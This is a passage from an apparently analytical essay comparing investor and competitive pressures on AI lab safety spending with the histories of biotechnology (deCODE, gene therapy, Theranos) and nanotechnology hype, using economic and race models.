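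A lab that paid engineers for launch dates or revenue should therefore expect less safety testing, even from engineers who care about safety. A separate safety team on fixed pay would protect its members' time, but someone would still have to divide chips and money between that team and the others, and that person would face the same incentive to neglect safety. An employer who sees the damage can reduce the bonus, whereas a lab's board can't choose how strongly the share price responds to a new model.

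### Prices that a company can't justify

In *Agency Costs of Overvalued Equity* (2005), Jensen came to see the stock market as a possible cause of bad management. He considers companies whose shares cost far more than they are worth, by something like 100% or 1,000%. By definition, such a company can't deliver the performance that would justify its price, except by luck. Once its managers have used up their good projects, they have to either disappoint investors or pretend to meet their expectations.

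Jensen describes pretending as a sequence. Managers first use the overpriced shares to buy other companies, which makes their own company appear to grow. They then spend cheap capital on risky projects that investors like but that lose money on average. Eventually they manipulate the accounts, and some commit fraud. Jensen guessed that Enron, the energy company that collapsed in 2001, was worth about $30 billion when its market value peaked at $70 billion, and that its managers destroyed the $30 billion while defending the excess $40 billion. Between 1997 and 2001, the telecommunications company Nortel bought 19 companies for more than $33 billion, much of it paid in its own shares, and then closed down most of what it had bought.

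The obvious solution is to let the share price fall early, but Jensen thought the board would probably tell a chief executive who proposed this that it could find someone else. He argued that paying managers in shares only strengthens their wish to defend the price. He also argued that the problem can arise even if investors use all public information correctly, because managers may know something that investors don't.

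Jensen's argument rests on examples rather than a formal model, and it doesn't establish how many managers would defend a share price they knew was too high. It is also easy to misapply to AI. A lab with a 10% chance of success will probably fail even if it is fairly priced, so its failure would not prove that investors had overpaid. The argument applies only when managers learn that success has become much less likely and investors haven't lowered their own estimates.

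Benmelech, Kandel and Veronesi (2010), in *Stock-Based Compensation and CEO (Dis)Incentives*, model a company whose opportunities grow quickly until some random date, then slowly. The chief executive can postpone that date by working hard but can't prevent it, and only the chief executive notices when it comes. Investors don't see what the company invests and judge it by its dividends. The chief executive receives a steady flow of shares and sells them at once, so pay rises and falls with the share price.

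Small changes in expected growth can greatly change a company's share price. A share that will pay a $1 dividend next year is worth $50 if investors require a 10% return and expect the dividend to grow by 8% a year forever, since 1/(0.10 − 0.08) = 50. At 4% growth, it is worth about $17. A chief executive who admits that growth has slowed from 8% to 4% would therefore lose two-thirds of the pay that comes from shares, even if the slowdown was not their fault.

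Under a wide range of conditions, the chief executive in the model hides the slowdown. To hide it, the chief executive must keep paying the dividends of a fast-growing business. At first the company has spare cash because it has fewer good projects, and the chief executive stores this cash in projects that lose money instead of returning it to shareholders. Later the dividends outgrow what the business earns, so the chief executive skips good investments and runs down the company's capital. When the cash runs out, investors discover the slowdown, the share price crashes and the chief executive loses the job. Investors anticipate all this and pay less for the shares from the start, but they can't tell when the slowdown has happened.

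In Stein's model, managers waste about the same amount every year. In the later model by Benmelech and colleagues, the damage builds up unseen, so a company can look healthy until shortly before it fails. A fixed salary would make it easy for a chief executive to be honest but remove the reason to work hard. Benmelech and colleagues therefore recommend some shares plus a bonus for revealing bad news, such as generous severance pay. Using plausible numbers, they calculate that shares should make up no more than 40% of a chief executive's pay at most companies, and less where growth is fastest.

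The model fits AI companies only partly. Benmelech and colleagues concede that it is extreme to assume investors learn nothing about a company's investments, and growing labs attract investors more with revenue and new AI models than with dividends. Still, after a disappointing training run, a lab's managers could know well before outsiders that progress had slowed. If they owned many shares that they could soon sell, they would have the same motive as the managers in the model. We would then expect them to make confident capability claims and spend heavily, which outsiders could not distinguish from real confidence that progress was continuing.

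### Races between labs

Competition can produce low safety spending even without investors. In *Racing to the Precipice* (2013), Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman imagine n teams trying to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has an ability drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1. Its score is ability minus safety, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability s and causes a disaster otherwise. A working AI is worth 1 to the team that built it and 1 − e to every other team, where e is "enmity", or how much a team minds losing to a rival. A disaster is worth 0 to everyone.

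Suppose that no team knows anyone's ability, including its own, and that one team lowers its safety by a tiny amount. For each unit of safety it gives up, its chance of winning rises by 1/μ, and winning instead of losing is worth s × e. But it would have won with probability 1/n anyway, and in those cases it has only made a disaster more likely. The gain equals the loss when se/μ = 1/n, so each team chooses

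s = μ/(en),

or full safety if the formula gives more than 1. With μ = 1 and e = 1, two teams choose s = 0.5 and a disaster has a probability of 50%. With five teams the probability is 80%. If enmity falls to 0.5, two teams take every precaution, and the risk disappears.

In the two-team race with μ = 1 and e = 1, the risk rises from 50% to 67% when each team learns its own ability, because weak teams skimp on safety to catch up. Adding teams can reduce the risk when teams know only their own ability and ability matters much more than skimping on safety, because a strong team is more likely to win without skimping in a larger field.

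Investors don't appear in this model, but they could affect enmity. A lab whose valuation assumes that it will lead the industry loses more when a rival wins than one whose valuation assumes that it will come third. If so, investor pressure and competition partly overlap, and no measurement will completely separate their effects.

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms that divide limited resources between speed and safety as they race to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do a wide range of mental work at least as well as people. When the same total resources are spread over more firms, more goes to speed and the risk of catastrophe rises. Beyond a critical number of firms, they keep racing even though reaching AGI has a negative expected value for them. Dziuda told the Harris School of Public Policy (2026), where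 she teaches, that a catastrophe would hit a firm whether or not it took part, so it might as well try to win. By this reasoning, a company that warns about AI while rushing to build it is being consistent, and may sincerely want rules that slow everyone down.

In this model, giving each firm more money always brings AGI sooner, but the effect on risk depends on how many firms are competing. Below a critical number of firms, extra money from investors can reduce risk because firms spend some of it on safety, but above that number it could increase risk.

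Models with other assumptions predict different outcomes. In *AI Safety and Competition* (2026), Choi, Jeon and Menicucci find that competition can make firms release AI too early, to gain from being first, or too late, because each prefers to learn from a rival's experiments. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) models two firms that can race, slow down or pause while safety knowledge improves at a fixed rate. In this model, tied firms both pause while their technology is only slightly ahead of what is safe, but race once it is far ahead. Pausing becomes easier to sustain if the firms bear some of society's losses.

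Race models usually assume that players calculate their best move. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) reports an experiment in which pairs of people chose repeatedly between safe and unsafe development. Players chose the unsafe option more often when they fell behind, which the paper attributes to the race rather than to a taste for risk. Companies may behave differently because, unlike the players, they have boards, regulators and customers.

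### Who should give up computing power for safety

A lab that wants to do more safety research must take compute, the computing power used to train, study and run models, from something else. In *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (2026), Li Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, asks whether it should come from customers or from capability research, which makes models more powerful. Gan models the period from when AI can do the engineering work of AI research until it surpasses human scientists in every field. The lab starts with 50% of its compute in capability research, 5% in safety research and 45% serving customers, and its total compute doubles every six months. At full speed, the period lasts 18 months and carries a 75% chance that humans lose control of AI. Gan takes both figures from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group.

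The danger at any moment has two sources, the models already in use and the training of stronger ones. Safety research adds to a stock of knowledge, S, that multiplies both by e^(−S). If H is the danger added up over the whole period, the probability of catastrophe is

P = 1 − e^(−H),

so a probability of 75% means H is about 1.39. A regulator tries to make H as small as possible without costing customers more than a set amount of service, or delaying any advance by more than 12 months.

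Compute from either source supports the same extra safety research, but taking it from capability research also slows progress. This gives safety knowledge longer to build up before each new danger arrives, but it also leaves people exposed to existing models for longer. The delay is moderate because the lab's compute keeps growing. Halving the share of compute used for capability research lengthens the 18 months to about 22. Customers wait longer for better models and for the compute that the lab can release once capability research is finished.

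Who should fund safety depends on how much of the released compute customers could use. If they could use all of it at once, they would lose a lot from delay and would do better to fund safety by accepting less service now. If they could use none of it, capability research should help fund safety too. In the baseline, the answer switches when customers' share of compute after the period is 63.5%. Spending a service budget of 11.5% on customer-funded safety, most of it early, lowers the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 51%, or from 25% to 14% if the starting chance is lower. H falls by about half in both cases.

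Which source of compute is cheaper also depends on how compute is split before the period ends. When capability research takes more than 64% of compute, it becomes the cheaper source even if customers could use all the compute it frees. Gan notes that, according to one frontier lab's 2026 accounts, at least 73% of its compute spending didn't go to serving paying customers. That suggests the compute should come from capability research, although some of that 73% may go to serving free users or to other purposes.

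The regulator makes the decisions in this model, and the lab has no aims of its own. We can therefore use it to judge what we would give up for more safety, but not to explain why a lab chose to spend little on it. In Gan's companion paper, *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026), three competing labs choose their own speed. They finish the dangerous period in 18 months, while a common rule that served their joint interests would extend it to 69 months. In this model, release pace affects the risk far more than the safety budget does. The common rule would cut the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 4.1%, while requiring every lab to spend 25% of its compute on safety, without slowing the race, would cut it only to 53.6%.

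Gan attributes much of the labs' haste to competition for commercial leadership, and most of the rest to each lab bearing only part of the danger it creates. The share attributed to each cause depends on which one the calculation removes first. When the results from both orders are averaged, competition accounts for 65% of the extra risk if the chance of catastrophe at full speed is 75%, and 44% if that chance is 25%.

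These percentages should be read with caution because Gan assumes that racing labs put half their compute into capability research, then chooses the strength of the contest that makes this their best decision. Anything else that makes labs hurry, including investors who reward early results, would therefore appear in the model as competition. The model shows that competition is enough to explain the assumed speed, but it doesn't rule out a role for investors.

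### Numbers that nobody has measured

In Stein's model, managers underinvest whenever they care about today's price, investors forecast from visible results, and some useful spending is hidden. How much they underinvest depends on numbers that nobody has measured at a frontier lab. In the worked example, a lab that gives a fraction w of its weight to today's valuation spends 16 × (1 − w)² on safety, which is about 13 when w is 10% and less than 1 when w is 80%. The example also assumes that safety adds nothing to visible progress. If half of safety's value were visible immediately, because safer models attracted customers, a lab with w = 50% would spend 9 instead of 4.

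No one has measured the share of the harm that a lab would bear either, and nobody could measure it in advance for a catastrophe. Enmity and μ in Armstrong and colleagues' model have no agreed unit. Nobody knows whether the present number of labs is above or below Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues' critical number, so we can't yet use their model to predict whether another $100 billion of investment would make AI safer or more dangerous. The 75% in Gan's models is a judgment, and Gan assumes that half of the baseline safety learning needs no dedicated compute. If the true share is smaller, slowing capability research becomes a less attractive way to improve safety.

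Investors' reaction to visible progress may be the easiest of these numbers to estimate. Now that Anthropic is listed, economists can compare how far its share price moves after a new model, a revenue figure or a safety report. They would need to separate those movements from the effects of news about rivals and the wider market. At the beginning of December 2026, they had about two weeks of trading data.

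## Biotechnology: promises checked by clinical trials

Drug companies, like AI labs, spend years raising money on the prospect of future profits. But they can't sell a new drug until a regulator has examined evidence from clinical trials, and those trials have shown whether many of the promises that investors paid for were true. Some biotechnology products can be sold without such trials, so the field also includes examples of what happens without them.

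### What a company must prove before it sells a drug

In the United States, a company first tests a new drug in the laboratory and on animals, then asks the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) for permission to try it on people. Phase 1 trials look mainly for a safe dose, usually in 20 to 100 people. Phase 2 trials give the drug to up to several hundred patients to see whether it seems to work. Phase 3 trials involve hundreds or thousands of patients and usually compare the drug with a placebo or an existing treatment. Only then can the company apply to sell the drug. By the FDA's rough figures, 70% of drugs get through Phase 1, 33% of those get through Phase 2, and up to 30% of those get through Phase 3, so at most about 7% get through all three (0.70 × 0.33 × 0.30 ≈ 0.07).

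Trial results also limit what a company can claim to investors. Ignoring costs and delays, a drug that would be worth $1 billion if it succeeds is worth about $70 million when Phase 1 begins, $100 million after passing Phase 1 and $300 million after passing Phase 2. Between trials, a chief executive can persuade investors that the odds of success are better than these values imply. But if Phase 3 fails, the drug is worth close to nothing, whatever the chief executive said. Some small companies with only one drug push it into the next trial despite weak results, but they still can't sell it without approval.

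Neither the United States nor the European Union requires AI labs to show in staged trials, as drug companies must, that a general model is safe and effective before people use it. A biotechnology founder who exaggerates to investors may waste their money, but still has to get the drug through trials before selling it. An AI lab can release a model the same week it makes a bold claim about it. Drug trials would be hard to copy for AI, however, because a drug company seeks approval to treat a particular disease, while people use a general model for thousands of purposes its makers never listed.

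### deCODE and the sale of a future

When scientists announced a draft of the human genome in June 2000, President Bill Clinton predicted that genome science would "revolutionize the diagnosis, prevention, and treatment of most, if not all, human diseases", according to *The Fortunes of Genomic Medicine*. Clinton wasn't selling shares, so investor pressure can't fully explain such promises. Companies made similar promises, though. deCODE genetics, which the neurologist Kari Stefansson founded in 1996, promised to find the genes behind common diseases by combining Icelanders' medical records, family trees and DNA. Mike Fortun's *Promising Genomics* investigates how this plan made deCODE one of the richest and most controversial genomics companies.

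deCODE genetics started with $12 million from American venture capital firms. In February 1998, when it had almost no record of finding genes, the Swiss drug company Roche promised it $200 million over five years, according to Fortun's *Open Reading Frames*. That sum was a maximum and depended partly on milestones. In its *Amendment No. 5 to S-1* (2000), a draft prospectus, deCODE reported total revenue of about $29 million for 1998 and 1999 together. It had identified 12 candidate disease genes and validated none. At $16 a share, the middle of the proposed price range, investors would have valued the company at about $662 million, or 40 times its 1999 revenue.

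Iceland's state banks bought deCODE shares before the public offering, encouraged journalists to spread good news about the company, and resold the shares to the public. Fortun reports that some 6,000 Icelanders paid between $30 and $65 a share, many of them using second mortgages or other loans. Shares began trading on Nasdaq in July 2000 at $18 and later fell to about $9. The company's filing confirms that about 11 million shares traded over 13 months before the offering, but it does not confirm the prices.

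Fortun describes genomics companies as "story stocks", whose price depends unusually heavily on the story people tell about their future. American law makes such stories less risky to tell. Section 78u–5 of the U.S. Code's *Title 15—Commerce and Trade*, which Congress passed in 1995, gives listed companies some protection when investors sue over a forward-looking statement, such as a revenue forecast or a product plan. A company can avoid liability by labeling the statement as a forecast and adding meaningful warnings about what could go wrong. Without adequate warnings, it can still win if the investors fail to prove that the speaker actually knew the statement was false or misleading. The protection could cover "We expect to sell a heart drug within five years" but not "Our heart drug has passed Phase 2", which describes something that has already happened.

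The protection covers only private lawsuits, so the government can still bring a case. It also excludes initial public offerings and companies that do not yet have to file regular reports with the SEC. The law therefore did not protect deCODE's draft prospectus, which included a page warning that its forward-looking statements were "only predictions". The Roche deal and the trading in Iceland also happened before the law covered deCODE. The law made it easier for deCODE to keep promoting its prospects once its shares were listed, but it can't explain how the company raised its first money.

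deCODE soon had to build the database it had promised, and it planned to spend about $80 million from the offering on a system linking the health records to genetic and family data. Iceland's parliament had approved the database in December 1998, after deCODE and its lawyers drafted the first version of the law, Fortun reports. The law presumed consent unless people opted out, which nearly 20,000 Icelanders, about 7% of the population, eventually did. When deCODE filed its draft prospectus, it had no agreements with hospitals to collect the records, and the Icelandic Medical Association opposed the project.

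The public risked losing privacy and control over medical information. Iceland's National Bioethics Committee had drawn up consent procedures that deCODE did not want to follow, and in the summer of 2000 the health minister dismissed the whole committee. Fortun connects the two events. The timing fits, but it does not establish the minister's motive. In *Ragnhildur Guðmundsdóttir vs. The State of Iceland* (2003), the Icelandic Supreme Court ruled that a woman could keep her dead father's records out of the database and found the law's privacy safeguards inadequate. Gertz (2004), in *An analysis of the Icelandic Supreme Court judgement on the Health Sector Database Act*, called the ruling a triumph for the project's opponents. deCODE never completed the database.

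The company also tried to develop DG031, a drug to prevent heart attacks, and for this it had to satisfy the FDA. deCODE genetics (2004) announced that a Phase 2 trial had met its main goals, which were tolerability and lower levels of two substances linked to inflammation. The trial therefore did not show that the drug prevented heart attacks. For Phase 3, the company and the FDA agreed in advance on what the trial would measure and how to analyze the results (deCODE genetics, 2006), which left the company little room to choose a more flattering measure afterward.

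deCODE then suspended the trial itself. Routine tests had found that the tablets dissolved more slowly as they aged, according to Pharmaceutical Business Review's *Decode suspends phase III trial of heart drug*. The fault raised no safety concerns, but the company feared that the tablets would eventually release too little of the drug. Investors would have preferred good news, yet a trial with weak tablets would have spoiled the only evidence that could win approval. The company therefore had a selfish reason to be careful.

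By June 2009, deCODE had debts of $313.9 million and assets of $69.9 million, according to *deCODE files for bankruptcy* (Akst, 2009). CBS News attributed its collapse partly to a cycle in which a falling share price made it harder to raise money. The promise that Icelandic genetics would produce discoveries came much closer to being true than the promise that those discoveries would make money. deCODE's researchers had published at least 30 papers in leading journals in the previous two years, and the drug company Amgen later bought the business for $415 million, according to *A review of the key issues associated with the commercialization of biobanks*.

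### Gene therapy and the death of Jesse Gelsinger

Gene therapists try to treat disease by giving a patient's cells a working copy of a gene, often delivered in a modified virus. Doctors began the first approved American treatment in 1990, on a four-year-old girl with an inherited immune deficiency. Some promoters expected large profits as well as cures. *Promises Past and Future* quotes a prediction that exclusive rights to gene sequences would let companies "control the next era of health care".

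Both taxpayers and investors funded gene therapy. By 1995, the US National Institutes of Health was spending about $200 million a year on it. That year, a panel led by the scientists Stuart Orkin and Arno Motulsky found that no trial had definitively shown a benefit to patients. The panel blamed researchers and their sponsors in universities, government and industry for overselling the results. Researchers therefore had a reason to exaggerate when they needed government grants, not only when they needed investors.

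James Wilson directed a gene therapy institute at the University of Pennsylvania and had founded a company, Genovo, that helped fund it in return for the right to commercialize its discoveries. Wilson and the university both owned stakes in Genovo. When another company bought it in 2000, Wilson reportedly received shares worth $13.5 million and the university shares worth $1.4 million, according to Robert Steinbrook's chapter on the case in *The Oxford Textbook of Clinical Research Ethics* (2008). This arrangement gave both a financial reason to want the institute's trials to continue and succeed.

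One of those trials tested a treatment for an inherited liver disorder that lets ammonia build up in the blood. Jesse Gelsinger, who was 18, had a mild form that he controlled with drugs and a low-protein diet. The Phase 1 trial was meant to find a safe dose, and nobody expected it to cure him. On September 13, 1999, doctors put tens of trillions of virus particles carrying a corrective gene into his liver. He had a violent immune reaction and died four days later.

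FDA inspectors found that his ammonia level had been above the trial's limit shortly before treatment. They also found that earlier patients had suffered liver damage serious enough that the researchers should have stopped the trial and told the agency. The consent form did not mention that monkeys had died after receiving a similar treatment. In 2005, the Justice Department settled civil claims that the researchers had misreported their findings. The University of Pennsylvania paid $517,496 and the Children's National Medical Center in Washington paid $514,622. Wilson and the other researchers accepted restrictions on their work with patients, and none of the parties admitted wrongdoing.

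Nobody established that Wilson's shares caused these failures. The university had kept Wilson from recruiting and treating patients because of the financial interest, and the consent form disclosed that Wilson, Genovo and the university would benefit from a success. Scientific ambition and hope of helping sick babies could have led to the same decisions. Poor reporting was also common in similar trials. When NIH asked about them after Gelsinger's death, researchers disclosed 691 serious adverse events, only 39 of which they had previously reported to the agency as its rules required.

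Staged trials protect future customers by exposing a small number of volunteers first, and the case shows that those volunteers depend on the honesty of the people running the trial. If researchers hide early warnings, a trial can put people in danger while appearing to be a safeguard.

After Gelsinger's death, the FDA suspended the institute's human trials, and the government required closer monitoring of gene therapy trials. The American Society of Gene Therapy told researchers who selected or treated patients not to own shares in the companies sponsoring their trials. In two trials in Paris and London, gene therapy restored the immune systems of most of the 20 boys treated, but five developed leukemia and one of them died. European regulators approved their first gene therapy in 2012. The FDA approved Luxturna, for an inherited form of blindness, in 2017, and Zolgensma, for a fatal muscle-wasting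 disease, in 2019. Zolgensma uses a type of virus that Wilson's laboratory discovered. These approvals fulfilled part of gene therapy's original promise, about 20 years later than many people had expected.

Regulators can still accept weaker evidence. In 2023 the FDA gave early approval to Elevidys, a gene therapy for Duchenne muscular dystrophy, because it raised the level of a muscle protein. A later trial missed its main goal, but the agency expanded the approval in 2024. In July 2025 it asked the manufacturer, Sarepta, to stop distributing the treatment after patients died of liver failure.

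### Theranos and tests that needed no approval

Elizabeth Holmes founded Theranos in 2003 and promised a small machine that could run a full range of blood tests on a few drops from a finger. Investors put in more than $700 million, at valuations of up to $9 billion. According to the SEC's 2018 complaint, Holmes and the company's president, Ramesh Balwani, told investors that Theranos would earn more than $100 million in 2014 and that the US military used its machines in Afghanistan. Theranos earned little more than $100,000 that year, and the military never used the machines there.

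The pharmacy chain Walgreens had invested in Theranos and agreed to offer its tests in stores starting in 2013, which gave Theranos a deadline, but the machine was not ready. The SEC alleged that Theranos went ahead by modifying analyzers from other manufacturers, and that its own device performed only about 12 of the more than 200 tests the company offered. Holmes and Balwani could have told Walgreens and the investors that they needed more time, but that would have contradicted what they had already said the machine could do.

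A drug company in the same position would have had to stop. Theranos could proceed because of an exception for laboratory-developed tests, which a laboratory designs and performs itself. Walgreens stores mostly collected blood, which Theranos analyzed in its own laboratories. The FDA claimed authority over laboratory-developed tests but mostly did not use it, and the tests did not need its clearance, as RAPS's *FDA warns three companies over DTC genetic tests* explained. Another agency inspected laboratories' staff and procedures but did not require companies to prove to the FDA that each test was accurate before selling it.

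Patients took part in the first large test of Theranos's technology without knowing it. Arizona's attorney general found that the company had sold more than 1.5 million tests to about 176,000 people in the state and later voided or corrected about 10% of the results. Company-wide, Theranos voided two years of results from its own device. A wrong result could lead a patient to take an unnecessary drug or miss a needed one. The problems became public after employees spoke to regulators and the *Wall Street Journal*. In January 2016, federal inspectors reported that problems at the company's California laboratory put patients in immediate danger.

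In January 2022, a federal jury convicted Holmes of defrauding investors but acquitted her on the charges concerning patients. Another jury convicted Balwani on all 12 counts of defrauding investors and patients. The judge sentenced Holmes to 135 months in prison and Balwani to 155, and an appeals court upheld both convictions in February 2025. The case shows how quickly a false claim to investors can reach patients when a company needs no approval to sell. Because Theranos was an extreme case of fraud, we can't infer from it how often ordinary optimism leads to unsafe products.

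deCODE offers a less extreme example of the same gap. While its heart drug had to go through trials, it could sell a genetic scan directly to consumers, with estimates of their risk of various diseases. *Proprietary Algorithms for Polygenic Risk* describes a comparison of the scan with those of two rivals, 23andMe and Navigenics. The three companies' estimates were about equally accurate across a population, but for individual customers they differed by an unacceptable amount. For atrial fibrillation, a heart rhythm disorder, all three were barely better than guessing.

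The FDA's *deCODEme Complete Scan* (2010), a letter to the scan's maker, classified the scan as a medical device. Bloomberg Law's *FDA Asserts Authority Over Genetic Test Products Sold Directly to Consumers* (2010) reported that it was one of five letters in which the agency asked for applications for products already on sale. In 2013, more than five years after 23andMe began selling its test, the FDA told the company that it still had no assurance that the company had validated the test. A company with a product already on the market can collect revenue while a regulator asks for evidence, and delay costs it much less than it would cost a drug developer.

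The FDA issued a rule in 2024 to bring most laboratory-developed tests under full review. Laboratories sued, and a federal court in Texas struck the rule down in March 2025. The agency withdrew it that September, which left open most of the gap that Theranos had used.

### How promises looked before and after

People in these fields often remember their own optimism as other people's. In *A Sociology of Expectations*, Brown and Michael (2003) studied xenotransplantation, the use of animal tissue and organs in human patients. They interviewed scientists, surgeons, regulators and others close to the field, held discussion groups with the public, and compared these accounts with documents going back two decades or more. In the early 1990s, researchers had hoped that genetically modified pigs would solve the shortage of donor organs, and one British company expected to begin human trials in 1996.

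A decade later, nearly everyone Brown and Michael interviewed described that hope as naive. Researchers had thought the main obstacle was an immediate immune attack on the new organ, but there were other immune barriers after it. Some interviewees also blamed drug companies, which had expected a huge market for anti-rejection drugs, and a prominent scientist who had raised expectations too high.

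A kidney surgeon and a biotechnology researcher disagreed about whether stem cells, the newer hope, would run into the same problems as animal-to-human transplants. The surgeon thought they would not, because stem cells did not go against basic biology as putting a pig's kidney into a person did. The researcher, who was closer to the laboratory work, expected the same problems and said that scientists needed money and "the pressure is to hype". Brown and Michael see the certainty trough in this difference, with people who know the work at first hand expressing more doubt. But they add that the same scientist can be doubtful as a researcher and confident as an entrepreneur. Both attitudes may be real, which makes it harder to judge whether a scientist's claims are sincere.

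They also point out that the people who gain from a promise often do not bear the losses when it fails. Entrepreneurs can benefit as soon as the share price rises, then move to the next promising field, leaving the losses to later investors, patients and governments. The deCODE shares sold to Icelanders fit this account better than gene therapy does, since Wilson's career suffered for years. The study's evidence is mostly a small set of interviews, and people who watched a field disappoint may overstate their earlier doubts. Their later pessimism may also have gone too far, since in February 2025 the FDA cleared United Therapeutics to begin a trial of kidneys from gene-edited pigs.

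Nightingale and Martin (2004), in *The myth of the biotech revolution*, used several measures of the industry's output to check whether biotechnology as a whole had delivered what its promoters promised. If it had transformed drug discovery, output should have risen at least as fast as spending on research and development. They found that output had not kept up, and concluded that the technology was spreading slowly, as earlier medical technologies had. With three colleagues, they reached a similar conclusion in a longer assessment, also called *The myth of the biotech revolution* (2007). They warned that unrealistic expectations lead to poor investments and distract people from what they already know about preventing disease.

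Cockburn (2007), in *Is the Pharmaceutical Industry in a Productivity Crisis?*, thought that the apparent decline in productivity was greatly exaggerated. Properly adjusted figures show smaller growth in spending and a less severe fall in research output. Counting only biologics, which companies make from living cells or organisms, understates biotechnology's contribution, because chemists also used genetic methods to find conventional drugs. Biologics made up only 119 of the 1,222 new drugs that the FDA approved between 1950 and 2008.

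Even a precise count would not show how much of the spending the promises caused. Companies might have spent the same money because governments demanded larger trials, or because the remaining diseases were harder to treat. The slow results are strong evidence that the promoters' timetable was wrong, but they provide only weak evidence that investors forced promoters to offer it.

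## Nanotechnology: large forecasts and a small safety budget

Nanotechnology is the study and control of matter between about 1 and 100 nanometers in size. A sheet of paper is about 100,000 nanometers thick. Materials can behave differently at this scale. A gold ring, for example, barely reacts with anything, but tiny gold particles can speed up chemical reactions. Promoters of nanotechnology made promises as large as those of the genomics companies, but made many of them to win government funding. The US government reported every year how much of its nanotechnology spending went to safety research, while AI labs rarely publish a comparable figure.

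### One name for old and new research

In a 1959 talk, the physicist Richard Feynman described controlling matter atom by atom, without using the word "nanotechnology". By 2000, materials physicists, chemists and biochemists were using the word for work that many of them had started under other names. *Expectations in Nanotechnology and in Energy* (Borup and Konrad, 2004) called it an umbrella term, much as "membrane technology" had been, and noted that some scientists found the label limiting as well as useful.

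President Clinton announced the National Nanotechnology Initiative in January 2000. The Initiative has no research money of its own. Federal agencies choose their own projects, and officials add up the spending that counts as nanotechnology. *The National Nanotechnology Initiative Supplement to the President's 2016 Budget*, from the National Science and Technology Council, says that some agencies request money for general research and only later find that part of it went to nanotechnology. We therefore can't tell from a rising total how much new research was funded because of the promises.

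*Nanotechnology* (2008), an audit for Congress by the Government Accountability Office, lists some of the National Nanotechnology Initiative's ambitious early goals, including materials ten times stronger than steel but much lighter, computer chips millions of times better, and ways to detect tumors only a few cells in size. Clinton warned that some goals might take more than 20 years, but the National Cancer Institute was less cautious. In 2004 it started a five-year, $145 million nanotechnology program, and its director called the technology a key part of a plan to end death and suffering from cancer by 2015, according to Sargent's *Nanotechnology and Environmental, Health, and Safety* (2009).

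The plan failed, but funding continued. The National Science and Technology Council's *National Nanotechnology Initiative Supplement to the President's 2026 Budget* (2026) reports that the National Institutes of Health, which include the cancer institute, spent $765 million on nanotechnology in 2024, more than any other agency. In this case, missing a specific, dated promise seems to have had few consequences for those who made it. Congress had other reasons to fund medical research, and the official who set the deadline had left the institute years before that date.

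### The trillion-dollar forecast

The best-known forecast came from the National Science Foundation, one of the Initiative's main funders. In *Societal Implications of Nanoscience and Nanotechnology* (2001), Mihail Roco, an engineer who had led the planning of the Initiative, and the sociologist William Sims Bainbridge predicted a world market of $1 trillion a year within 10 to 15 years. They added up estimates for different industries, many of them from experts at large companies. The five biggest, totaling $990 billion, were $340 billion for materials, $300 billion for electronics, $180 billion for drugs, $100 billion for chemical plants and $70 billion for aerospace.

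These sums counted the full price of products that would depend on nanotechnology, not the value it would add to them, so a $30,000 car that needs a $100 nanoscale coating would add $30,000 to the market. In 2004 Lux Research, a firm that sells advice about new technologies, used a similar method to forecast $2.6 trillion by 2014. People worried about nanotechnology also found such numbers useful, since a larger market meant more people would be exposed to the materials. GAO repeated the $2.6 trillion figure at the start of its audit of safety research.

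The trillion-dollar forecast came true by its own measure. GAO's *Nanotechnology* (2012) cites an estimate of $254 billion in worldwide sales for 2009, and the Congressional Research Service's *The National Nanotechnology Initiative* cites $731 billion for 2012. Lux's later counts put sales above $1 trillion before 2015. The $2.6 trillion forecast was much less accurate. Sales would have had to more than triple between 2012 and 2014 to reach it.

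But the products were mostly modest improvements, such as faster processors, lighter car parts, stain-resistant clothing and clear sunscreen. Chipmakers had been shrinking their components for decades and would probably have gone below 100 nanometers whether or not anyone called it nanotechnology, so much of the trillion dollars would have existed without the Initiative. An accurate forecast can therefore still give investors or voters a poor idea of what their money will achieve.

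### Drexler's molecular machines

The American engineer K. Eric Drexler had popularized the word "nanotechnology" with a much stranger promise. In *Engines of Creation* (1986), he proposed "assemblers", molecular machines that would hold reactive molecules in position and build almost any object from them. They could also build more assemblers, which would make production very cheap. Drexler warned that self-copying machines might escape control and consume the living world, a scenario known as "gray goo". Three months after Clinton announced the Initiative, the computer scientist Bill Joy cited this danger in the magazine *Wired* and urged researchers to give up some lines of work.

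Richard Smalley, who had shared a Nobel Prize for discovering a new form of carbon, argued in 2001 that assemblers were impossible. He said that to control a chemical reaction, a machine would need more "fingers" than could fit in a space a few atoms wide. Atoms would also stick to the fingers and not come off. Drexler replied in 2003 that assemblers would not need such fingers, because they would only have to bring the right molecules together, as cells already do when they build proteins. Smalley answered that the cell's machinery works in water and can't make steel or computer chips, and he accused Drexler of frightening children. In 2006, a National Research Council panel concluded that nobody could yet reliably predict what such machines might achieve, and recommended experiments.

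The dispute was awkward for promoters because Drexler's greatest promise and gravest warning both depended on assemblers, so they could not offer the benefits without answering questions about gray goo. Cynthia Selin's *Expectations and the Emergence of Nanotechnology* (2007) traced how the meaning of nanotechnology shifted toward nearer-term products, leaving Drexler at the field's margins. In *Nano-Hype* (2006), the communication scholar David Berube described how both supporters and opponents exaggerated, and how officials and business groups tried to keep Drexler's ideas away from the Initiative.

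Many chemists thought Drexler was wrong, so promoters didn't need a financial motive to reject assemblers. But promoters did not reject every distant vision. In 2002 Roco and Bainbridge edited a report that looked forward to connecting human brains to machines and to each other. Audétat (2022), in *Promising Technosciences in the Economy of Attention*, writes that such stories left many scientists and European officials uneasy. If promoters had objected to Drexler's ideas only because they were implausible, they should have been just as wary of these.

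### Nanosys and the limits of the label

In April 2004 the Californian company Nanosys tested what the nanotechnology label was worth to stock market investors by filing to raise roughly $100 million in a public share offering. It had many patents and well-known scientific advisers but no products on sale, and its small revenue came mainly from government grants and research partners. In August it withdrew the offering and blamed market conditions.

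Investors may have refused to pay for patents without products, but the market was also weak that summer, and even Google had to lower its offer price when it listed in the same month. We can conclude only that the label was not enough to sell the shares in a poor market. In 2000, when investors were much keener on genomics, deCODE had sold its shares without an approved drug.

After failing to sell shares to the public as a general nanotechnology company, Nanosys raised private money and concentrated on quantum dots, tiny crystals that improve the colors on television screens. It found customers for them.

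### What share went to safety

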